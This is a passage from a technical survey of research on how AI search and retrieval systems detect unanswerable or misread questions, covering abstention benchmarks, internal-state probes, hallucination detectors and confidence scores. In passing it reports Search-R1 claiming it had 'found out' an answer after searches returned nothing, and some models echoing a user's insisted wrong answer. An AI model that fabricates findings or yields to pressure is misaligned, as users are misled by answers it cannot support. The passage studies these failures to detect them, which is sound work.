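It is harder to judge how switching off the thinking modes affected the scores. More reasoning might help a model notice a broken link, but in AbstentionBench two models trained to reason abstained less than the models they came from. The bare prompt probably lowered the scores. In the study by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, a prompt that presented abstention as a valid response raised average abstention across six models from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. The multi-step test therefore shows how models behave when they haven't been told that a question may be faulty.

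### When the search tool admits failure

If agents mainly fail to notice a problem, a plain warning should help. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this in *Search Engines Never Say No* with 557 sound questions. They removed the passages containing the answers from the search index and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable, instead of returning its usual closest matches.

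The effect depended on the model. On average, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 24.4% of the questions with the ordinary tool and on 83.7% with the message that the search had failed. Their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on only 1.4% of questions with the ordinary tool and 3.2% with the message. They answered from memory and were right 39% of the time.

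Answering from memory is reasonable when the question is sound, so this doesn't show that the newer models would ignore a faulty one. They responded somewhat better when the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, told them to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence. They then abstained on 17.3% of questions. Search-R1, a small model trained to search by being rewarded for correct answers, behaved worst. After four messages in a row reporting that nothing had been found, it wrote that it had "found out" who the father of Laertes was.

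A message of this kind would not help with the question about "we", because the tool had good pages on the euro criteria and there was no failure to report.

### Can an agent abandon its own wrong answer?

An agent can also get a sound question wrong by forming an answer too early. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether evidence would then change its answer. They had four open models answer hard research questions from memory. When a model got one wrong, they put its wrong answer back into the conversation and asked again. They presented the answer either as the assistant's own confident statement ("The answer is...") or as the claim of a user who was certain and asked for confirmation.

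In the main experiment the models had no search tool. Their prompts included passages from relevant documents, at least one of which contained the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Some figures combine a reported rate with a reported change.

| Model | No earlier answer | Assistant states it confidently | User insists on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
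| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

When shown the right answer, three of the models almost always gave up their own wrong one, but Nemotron often did not. When the user was insistent, gpt-oss lost accuracy too, but more often by declining to answer than by agreeing with the user. The insistent version changed both the speaker and the wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked to confirm something.

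The earlier answer did more damage when the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the correct answer. Gemma abstained on 383 questions in this situation. When the conversation included its confident earlier answer, it still abstained on 190 of them but repeated the wrong answer on 160. This situation is closer to that of an agent with a faulty question, which also has relevant pages that don't contain an answer.

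Pagadala and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and studied about 25 questions closely. Even when the researchers placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with putting in an irrelevant passage.

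Nemotron gained less partly because it did not stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds. It then returned an empty reply, even when the software removed the search tool and prompted it for a final answer. Given the same passages and no search tool, it answered 89% of the same questions correctly. The wrong answers in these experiments came from memory before any search began, so the experiments don't show how well an agent recovers from a mistake made partway through a chain.

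## Do a model's internal states show that it is confused?

When a model doesn't mention a fault in the question, the text of its search run can't show whether it missed the fault or detected it, but its activations might. Reading them with a probe requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

### How to build a probe

For every token it processes, a language model computes a hidden state at each layer, which is a list of thousands of numbers. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built their probes from these states in four steps.

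1. They took about 600 questions from a dataset, half answerable and half not, and ran each through the model without letting it write a reply. They saved the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, by which point the model has processed the question and any passages.
2. They fitted a logistic regression to the saved states from one layer.
3. They divided the questions into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the parts.
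4. They repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled at random. AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, so the method doesn't produce good scores from nothing.

The classifier calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in it, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable. Researchers keep the classifier this simple because a more powerful one might learn the task itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probing study of reasoning, gives this reason, and also keeps all the states from one question on the same side of the split. States from a single chain of reasoning resemble one another, so a probe that had trained on some of them would have an unfair advantage on the rest.

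If a probe scores well on unseen questions, a weighted sum of the model's activations separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The model may still not use this information when it writes, and the information may not concern answerability. For example, if the unanswerable questions in a dataset often mention the future, a probe can score well by detecting words about the future.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) measured how much wording can contribute to the accuracy of probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got the full set of labels right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier given only which words occurred. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. These results indicate that the probe relied partly on wording but also on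 other information.

A question's difficulty can have a similar effect. When *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared answers to different questions, features of the questions predicted which answers were right about as well as the hidden states did. The hidden states still helped separate two answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

### Unanswerable questions that models answered anyway

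*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a model can encode that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. The researchers gave questions with accompanying passages to three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters, all now obsolete. For the unanswerable questions, the passage was related but lacked the answer. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish 400 answerable questions from 400 unanswerable ones, using the last layer's activations at the first token of the reply.

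The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions. Under "Own replies", a refusal counts as a detection. The hint is an instruction on what to do if the question has no answer. The last column gives the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the number of questions in each set.

| Dataset | Own replies | Own replies with hint | Probe, no hint | Calling everything unanswerable |
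|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

The model scored 5.7 on Natural Questions, which means that it declined only about 3% of the unanswerable questions, while the probe on the same model scored 86.1. This difference overstates the gap between what the model encoded and what it did. More than two-thirds of the questions in this test set were unanswerable, so the probe beat a classifier that ignores the question by only about five points. The results on the other two datasets are stronger evidence of a gap.

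Slobodkin and colleagues also trained probes on the model's first layer for comparison, and these scored between 15 and 48. This is a weak control because the first layer's numbers for a token reflect only that token, before the model has combined it with the rest of the prompt. The low scores therefore don't measure how well a classifier could do from the wording of the question.

They also tested whether one model, Flan-UL2, used this information. They removed the direction in its activations that separated answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions. Its F1 score for declining to answer fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the direction seems to have influenced its behaviour. The removal also reduced exact answers to answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%.

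In plots of the hidden states, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had correctly declined. This is more consistent with a weak signal of doubt than with a model fully recognizing that a question is unanswerable and hiding it. The hint led to many more refusals, but it also lowered the rate of exact answers to answerable questions by about 7 percentage points.

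### Do reasoning models "err knowingly"?

Researchers can also look for awareness by interrupting reasoning models partway through their reasoning. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined interruptions with probes in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 Distill and Qwen3 families. They tested the models on mathematics problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. One problem asked for the value of an expression containing ⊗ without defining the operation. Although instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, most of the models failed to do so on more than half of the problems.

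In some failures, the model invented the missing detail and gave an answer. In others, which the researchers call cognitive fixation, it kept reasoning until it reached its 10,000-token limit. The researchers stopped the fixation traces at each "wait" and the invented-answer traces at paragraph breaks. At each stop, they asked the model for its answer and, separately, asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable.

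When interrupted, a model could reply "I don't know" on more than half of the problems where it had become stuck, and on a notable share of those where it had gone on to invent an answer. Many of its explanations of why a problem was unanswerable were also correct. However, asking for such an explanation tells the model that the problem is unanswerable. A correct explanation therefore shows that the model can find the flaw once it knows there is one, but not that it knew about the flaw while answering.

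The probes provide evidence without such prompting. Liu and colleagues trained them on reasoning traces from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, and averaged each probe's estimates over the trace so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning continued and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. Late in a trace, though, the model may already have written that something is missing, and a probe could be detecting those words. Kamiński and colleagues later reduced this concern by reaching an AUROC of 0.87 with one of the same models on problems from the same collection, using only the model's internal states at the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning.

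It is still too strong to say that the models knowingly failed to abstain. In those cases, they answered "I don't know" at the stopping points less often, and with lower confidence, than when they went on to abstain. A faint or intermittent signal would produce this pattern, and the researchers conclude that the tendency to abstain is often too weak to stop the reasoning.

One method monitors a model's activations and, when they indicate that a problem is unanswerable, intervenes to encourage the model to abstain. On one dataset, this raised the abstention rate on unanswerable problems from 16.9% to 60.9% in the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two percentage points in both. The weakest model identified the actual flaw in only 53.2% of the unanswerable problems, so some of its additional refusals were right for the wrong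 reason.

### Answerability and correctness are different signals

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) mainly examines how much of a probe's success comes from the wording of the questions. The study used five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones such as "Did we invent math or discover it?". The questions come without passages. Probes on the models' hidden states detected the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier given only the words of the questions, with no language model, reached 0.87.

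So the wording of the questions alone could account for most of the probes' performance on SelfAware. The dataset takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and philosophical questions use different words from questions about dates and places.

Answer likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of its own answer, did far worse, though many systems use it as a confidence score. Even a classifier that Wagner trained on two such measures detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, and the score was lowest for the largest model.

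To find out what answer likelihood does measure, Wagner sorted the questions into three groups: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. The table shows each group's average on each signal for Gemma 2 2B, with 0 as the overall average.

| Signal | Answerable, right | Answerable, wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
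| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Answer likelihood separates right answers from both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions, but it barely distinguishes the last two from each other. The probe separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, whether or not the model answers them correctly. The same pattern appeared in the other four models. A probe trained without wrongly answered questions still grouped such questions with the answerable ones, so the training labels alone don't explain the pattern.

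The two signals diverge because a model can assign high likelihood to its answer even when the question is bad. Gemma's likelihood scores fell on questions about invented countries because the names were unfamiliar, and the scores detected these questions with an AUROC of 0.90. A false assumption about a familiar subject does not lower the scores in this way, and the model answers as fluently as it would any other question.

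Wagner tested this with CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. All the questions come from one source, so wording should help less in identifying the ones with false assumptions, and the word-based classifier scored only 0.59. Answer likelihood scored 0.49 to 0.58, at or near chance. Asking the models directly whether a question's assumptions were sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. Probes scored highest, at 0.69 to 0.78, depending on the model and method.

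This is better evidence of an internal signal than the 0.99 score on SelfAware, although the signal is much weaker. A signal of this strength can still improve behaviour. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise in 120 test questions. When instructed to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

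Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the model's challenges, but the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. Only about a quarter of the questions in CREPE have a false premise, and at that rate the share would rise from about 30% to about 50%.

A filter that uses both signals can reject unanswerable questions with one and poor answers with the other. Joren and colleagues' selective generation method similarly combines a model's confidence with a judgement about its context. Wagner's test of Llama on SelfAware contained only 16 right answers. A filter with a separate threshold for each signal kept 12 of them, while a filter on answer likelihood alone kept 5. Both filters met the same limits on answering unanswerable questions and showing wrong answers, though the limit on wrong answers was a lenient 50%.

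### Where probes carry over, and where they fail

A probe would be most useful if it also detected kinds of faults that were missing from its training examples. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether probes can do this in October 2026, using six newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems with a missing fact, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it unchanged on the others.

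The probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model, when tested on the dataset they came from. They also transferred well between datasets with the same kind of gap, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematics sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage sets, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.

The passage result matters most for RAG, and wording explains little of it. The MuSiQue set used each question twice, once with the passages it needed and once with a necessary passage replaced by a similar one without the answer. A classifier that weighted words by how distinctive they were scored 0.48 on this set, about the same as guessing. The models therefore encode something about how well passages fit a question, which the control in the 2023 study could not establish.

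When probes trained on one kind of gap were tested on another, results depended on the model and on which layer the probe read. Probes trained on SelfAware performed close to chance on one of the mathematics sets, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.57. After Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that was predictable from wording, the AUROCs for three of the six models rose to between 0.77 and 0.80. They did not establish whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing".

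Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. The researchers built 423 dialogues in which a user gives the details of a task one message at a time, and labelled each point by whether the model had enough information yet. For three of the four models tested, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had worked best on single questions. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank complete requests as less complete than incomplete ones. A model that used the probe to decide when to stop asking questions would have stopped too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

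New probes trained on the dialogues scored about 0.93, but much of that came from a message's position in the conversation, because later messages are more likely to complete a request. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same turn, the average fell to around 0.80. A classifier that saw only the user's words did equally well, so the activations contained the information but weren't needed to detect it.

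The last test used probes as gates that decide when a model should hold back. On single questions, the gate replaced the answer with a refusal whenever a probe trained on other kinds of data classified the question as unanswerable. This raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over the ordinary model, but a one-line instruction to abstain beat the gate by 5 to 9 points. The main problem was the threshold. For the two models examined in detail, the gate rejected 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions, although its ranking within each dataset was usually better than chance. A probe can have a good AUROC on new data and still need a different threshold there.

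In the dialogues, the gate used a probe trained on other conversations and made the model ask a clarifying question. A simulated user replied with one of the details it had not yet given. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly. The "perfect gate" uses the true labels, and "recap" has no gate but restates all the user's messages before the final answer.

| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Perfect gate | Recap |
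|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

The gate was good at detecting missing information. When it triggered a question, information was missing 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for questions asked at random points. Yet it clearly improved results for only two of the four models, and it made Qwen's results worse. Even the perfect gate did not help Qwen, so a better probe would not have solved the problem. The models often corrected an early answer once the remaining details arrived, so answering too soon did less harm. They also made poor use of the clarifications they received. Kamiński and colleagues advise against deploying these gates as a safeguard.

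That advice partly reflects the task. Someone who gets a one-line answer from a search assistant may never send the message that would correct it, so an early wrong answer would do more harm in search than in these dialogues.

### Copying from the page or recalling from memory

A model can also go wrong when its passages contain the answer, for example by naming Aileen Quinn for the 1999 *Annie* with all three cast lists in the prompt. The detector ReDeEP (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect this kind of error from how the model produces its reply. It relies on two kinds of component found in every layer of a standard language model. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and some, called copying heads, mainly carry it forward unchanged. Feed-forward layers supply much of the knowledge stored during training. Both add their output to a running total, which the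 model uses to predict the next token.

ReDeEP calculates its score as follows.

1. For each attention head and each token of the reply, it finds the 10% of context tokens that received the most attention.
2. It compares the average final-layer state of those tokens with that of the reply token. The external context score is high if the two are similar, which suggests that the text the head attended to made its way into the reply.
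3. It converts the running total into predictions for the next token just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The parametric knowledge score is the distance between the two predictions, so it is high if the layer changed the prediction a lot.
4. It adds up the parametric scores from selected late layers and subtracts the context scores from selected copying heads, with a weight fitted for each group. The average over the reply is the hallucination score.

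Sun and colleagues developed the method using Llama 2 7B and a set of replies that people had checked against the retrieved text. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was higher for faithful replies than for hallucinated ones. Late feed-forward layers contributed more to hallucinated replies. Heads often attended to the right text, but the model lost the information before it reached the reply.

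The researchers also added noise to the copying heads or amplified the selected feed-forward layers. Either change lowered the probability of a faithful reply more than the same change to other components did. This is evidence that these components affect whether a reply is faithful, rather than merely correlating with it.

On that dataset, the better of two versions of ReDeEP detected hallucinated replies with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 for three Llama models. The best competing method for each model scored 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71, so the gains were small. The gains on a second dataset were larger, ranging from 0.03 to 0.12. All three models are now several generations old.

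Later work has extended the idea to other material and other questions. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied models that retrieve facts from a database of linked entries, such as "*Conspiracy*, release year, 2001". Hallucinations were more common when the internal representation of the answer had little in common with the retrieved facts, and when attention concentrated on the shortest chain of facts between question and answer. A live system could not calculate the attention measure as described, because tracing that chain requires the correct answer. The paper also describes SEReDeEP, a successor that adds a measure of the model's uncertainty about meaning.

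In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what a correct reply depends on. Their method removes one sentence of the context at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the reply change, taking the sentence with the largest effect as the one the reply depends on most. The method identified the right sentence about 10.7% more often on average than earlier methods. Making the same comparison inside the model locates the attention heads and layers involved.

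Neither approach would flag a reply about the wrong film. Sun and colleagues limited ReDeEP to cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. If the context covers only the 2014 *Annie* and the model copies Quvenzhané Wallis from it, the copying heads have worked as intended and the hallucination score should be low. Removing one sentence at a time would correctly identify the 2014 cast list as the source of the answer, which could help a user who checked it.

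### A question without an answer and a misread question

The answerability probes can also miss misreadings, because their training labels only mark whether a question has an answer, either at all or in the passages provided. For "Who played Annie?" with the 2014 cast list, the label would be "answerable", and a perfect probe would predict that even if the model had misread the question. Detecting a misreading requires labels for whether the model interpreted the question as the user meant it.

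Some misreadings leave no trace in a model's internal states that a probe could detect. Suppose one user means a 1999 film and another means a 2014 film, but both type the same three words and receive the same passages. The model processes identical prompts, so its activations are identical until it begins to write, and they cannot show which user it has misunderstood.

A model's internal states might reveal that a question is ambiguous. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trained probes on pairs of ambiguous and clear questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and traced the signal to a small number of neurons. It used AmbigQA, the dataset on which models' stated judgements of ambiguity were unreliable. Such a probe would need a strict control for wording, because AmbigQA's clear rewrites often add a year or a title, and a simple classifier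 could learn to look for these.

Other misreadings contradict the prompt, as in the "BVI noise" example, and the model's activations could in principle contain a trace of the error. No published study seems to have trained a probe to find such misreadings in an assistant that answers from documents. The closest work is on mathematics and science questions in ten languages.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, distinguished a model's failures to understand a question from its failures to solve it. They gave the model each question twice, once unchanged and once with a reliable English translation at the start of its reasoning. If the translation turned a wrong answer into a right one, they labelled the original attempt a failure of understanding. For the easiest mathematics problems in Swahili, the translation raised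 Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29.3% to 88.0%, so most of its errors there came from misunderstanding the question.

They then tried to detect these failures from the original attempts alone. They had another model read the reasoning, asked the model to assess itself, measured token probabilities and trained classifiers, one of them on hidden states. The trained classifiers worked best. Translating only the questions that a detector flagged, about 20% of the total, raised average accuracy on the easiest problems from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%.

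This shows that a system can detect some misreadings without having the right answer, but these misreadings may be easier to detect than most. In one example, Qwen wrote "This is confusing" while working on a Swahili problem about oranges, then ignored the condition that one orange was bad. An assistant may hesitate less if it finds a page that matches its misreading.

The labels are also harder to obtain for retrieval, because they depend on a trusted statement of what the question means. For a mathematics problem, a professional translation provides that statement. The Duke experiment on lazy grounding has something comparable, a record of which runs adopted the neighbouring answer. One of its agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, is an open model, so researchers could examine its activations in those runs.

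## Can a confidence score catch a confident misreading?

Most developers can't read a commercial model's activations, but they can calculate a confidence score from its replies by asking how sure it is, or by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. A system can then withhold low-scoring answers, which is called selective generation. Withholding answers helps with a misread question only if the misreading lowers the score.

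### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on how badly calibrated a system is. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

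Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The table gives a worked example with 100 invented answers in three bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 (35 of 50) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 (21 of 30) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 (12 of 20) | 0.05 | 0.010 |

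The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the assistant's confidence scores were close to 100% but 15 of its answers were wrong.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. This assistant is right 68 times out of 100, so if it reported 68% confidence every time, its ECE would be 0 but its AUROC would be only 0.5. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer adds 0.90 to the sum at 95% confidence and 0.30 at 55%.

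A confidence score can be well calibrated without showing that a question is ambiguous. In the earlier example, 80 of every 100 users who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 2014 film. An assistant that always names Quvenzhané Wallis and claims to be 80% sure is perfectly calibrated on this question, but the other 20 users can't tell from the score that they need to name the film. An assistant may also claim to be 99% sure if its confidence covers only who starred in the 2014 film and not whether the user meant that film.

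### Counting how often the answers agree

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The model chooses its words with some randomness, so the answers can vary. A second model then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Aileen Quinn" and "It was Aileen Quinn" count as one. In its simplest version, the formula is

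entropy = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If three of five answers name Aileen Quinn and two name Quvenzhané Wallis, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A split of four to one gives 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61. Five identical answers give 0, the lowest possible value.

The method assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge will guess differently each time. That can be true when the model answers from memory. With retrieval, all five answers may depend on the same page.

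Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, explains the problem with a formula that averages over the contexts a retriever might return:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, context) × p(context | question)

Suppose a retriever returns only the 2014 *Annie* cast list in 98% of searches and only the 1999 list in the other 2%, and the model always copies the name it finds. If the system searches afresh for each of five answers, all five answers will be "Wallis" about 90% of the time (0.98 to the fifth power). If the retriever instead returns the 2014, 1982 and 1999 lists 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, all five answers will agree only about 3% of the time. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so the agreement reflects how consistent the retriever is, not whether it found the right film. If the system searches once and reuses the passages, all five answers will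 always agree.

Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. The search may keep returning the same coherent but wrong material, or it may keep returning nothing usable, so that the model answers from memory each time. Taking more samples doesn't help in either case, because every new sample starts from the same retrieval state.

### Five votes for the wrong pharaoh

One of Julka's test questions asks which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient structure at Abydos in Egypt. The right answer is Seti I, but the retriever returned material about Ramesses II, who has a neighbouring temple. GPT-4o-mini answered "Ramesses II" all five times, so the entropy was 0. As in lazy grounding, the system had found material about something closely related to what the user asked about.

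Julka's system, OntoGraphRAG, makes this kind of error easier to trace because it searches a knowledge graph. Software builds the graph by extracting people, places and other entities from the documents and recording how they are related. The search starts from the entities in the question and follows their links, and a log records its path. Julka ran three checks on each answer, one of which used the log. A higher score on any of them means more risk.

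| Check | What it measures | Condition for passing | Result for "Ramesses II" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | How far apart the five answers are when converted to embeddings | In the lower half for that question set | Close to 0, passes |
| Evidence | Whether the retrieved passages support or contradict the answer | 0.5 or less | 1.0, fails |
| Graph | How well links in the graph connect the question's entities to the answer | 0.5 or less | 0.44, passes |

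For the evidence check, a small language model labels each passage as supporting the answer, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is

(1 − (supporting − contradicting) / total) / 2

The score is 0.35 when four passages support the answer, one contradicts it and five are neutral. If every passage is neutral, the score is 0.5, which counts as a pass. For "Ramesses II", the score was 1.0 because every passage contradicted the answer.

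The graph check passed because the graph contained a path from the question to Ramesses II. The score is lowest when the path has the expected number of steps, and the check does not test whether the path's links express the relation the user asked about.

The evidence check caught this error only because the passages disagreed with the answer. In the *Annie* example, the passages would agree with the wrong answer, so it would probably pass every check. This happened with one of Julka's questions, about the Baltic Cup. The answers hardly varied, and the evidence and graph scores were both 0.00, the lowest possible risk, but the answer was wrong.

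### How many errors show no disagreement

To find out how common such errors are, Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from five public collections, one of them in two versions. The model answered each question five times with the graph system and five times with dense retrieval, the ordinary method of matching embeddings. The table shows the share of wrong answers that were zero-dispersion errors, where the model gave the same wrong answer all five times, with the number of wrong answers in brackets.

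| Question set | Dense retrieval | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical, yes/no/maybe) | 84% (25) | 67% (27) |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 9% (11) | 8% (12) |
| HotpotQA | 59% (78) | 46% (94) |
| HotpotQA, shared collection | 45% (58) | 18% (73) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79% (61) | 55% (76) |
| MuSiQue | 51% (47) | 42% (57) |
| All | 59% (280) | 42% (339) |

A filter based only on disagreement cannot single out these errors, but it can still be useful for the rest. Julka's measure of how far the answers spread ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 across the six sets with graph retrieval.

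Julka calls these "silent errors", but they differ slightly from silent failures. A model could give the same wrong answer five times and add a warning each time. It could also give a wrong answer without a warning, then a different answer on the next attempt.

The percentages depend on how strictly Julka defined agreement. In the table, the five answers count as agreeing only if they are almost identical in both wording and meaning. Requiring only the same meaning raises the totals to 67% for dense retrieval and 52% for graph retrieval, and allowing one of the five answers to differ raises them to 84% and 69%.

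They also depend on the number of samples. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.7, it will give that answer five times in a row about 17% of the time. Julka therefore took 20 samples for some questions. With dense retrieval on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 68% of the errors still showed no disagreement among the samples, compared with 79% at five samples. The two tests used different numbers of questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the extra samples clearly didn't remove the problem.

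The figures are weaker evidence of why a model repeats an error. Even if the search worked well, the model may be sure of something false, or the benchmark's own answer may be debatable. Yes/no questions also produce agreement easily because they have so few possible answers. Julka therefore treats 42% and 59% as upper bounds on how often lock-in causes an error.

Some evidence connects the errors to retrieval. In a separate run on the shared HotpotQA collection, the graph search began from nearly the same entities for all five samples. The 74 wrong answers tended to vary less when the retrieved material was more similar, but the correlations were weak (−0.23 to −0.30).

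Julka also tested a restricted version of the graph system, without the fallback searches it normally uses when the graph search finds nothing. On the clinical questions, all 48 zero-dispersion errors occurred when the search had returned nothing. The model was answering from memory, so the consistency of its answers reflected what it had learned in training. Logging empty searches would flag all 48 errors without any confidence score.

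The study has one author and used small question sets, one graph system and one answering model, GPT-4o-mini. That model dates from 2024 and is well behind current models. It also marked most of its own answers as right or wrong. On the questions with free-text answers, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same verdict 92% to 99% of the time, but no human experts checked the verdicts.

### Accepting only answers that pass all three checks

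Julka's three-check rule accepts an answer only if it passes all three checks. With graph retrieval, 69.7% of the system's 1,117 answers were right. The rule accepted 86 of them (7.7%), and 91.9% of those were right. It also rejected about nine-tenths of the right answers, so it could mark a few answers as safer than the rest but could not be used alone to choose which answers to show.

More than half of the accepted answers came from the clinical set, where all 48 were right. This result is less impressive because the system was already right on 94.6% of the clinical questions it answered, so a random choice of 48 answers would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Julka had also tuned the graph check on this set. On the other sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers were right (81.6%), compared with about 63% of all answers there.

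Much of the gain came from agreement among the five samples. When Julka accepted the same number of answers using only the samples' spread, 81.4% were right, so the evidence and graph checks added about ten points.

The evidence and graph checks flagged 134 of the 141 zero-dispersion errors with graph retrieval (95%), but they also flagged so many other answers that a warning would give users little information. About half of all answers passed the agreement check, and only 86 of those passed the other two. The two extra checks must therefore have flagged roughly 85% of the answers with little disagreement, including many right ones.

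Several of the seven errors that neither check flagged look like misreadings. In one, the model was asked for the real-life spouse of a film's lead actress and named her character's love interest. In another, it was asked for a singer's cause of death and gave the singer's name. Two more of the seven had disputable official answers. Julka read only the saved questions, answers and scores for these cases, so it isn't clear whether the passages supported the wrong answers.

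None of the three checks tests whether the answer fits the question. Julka suggests also checking that the path through the graph uses the relation in the question, so that "performed by" could not stand in for "died of". That might catch the error about the singer, but it would not help with *Annie*, because "played by" is the right relation for all three actresses.

### Asking the model how sure it is

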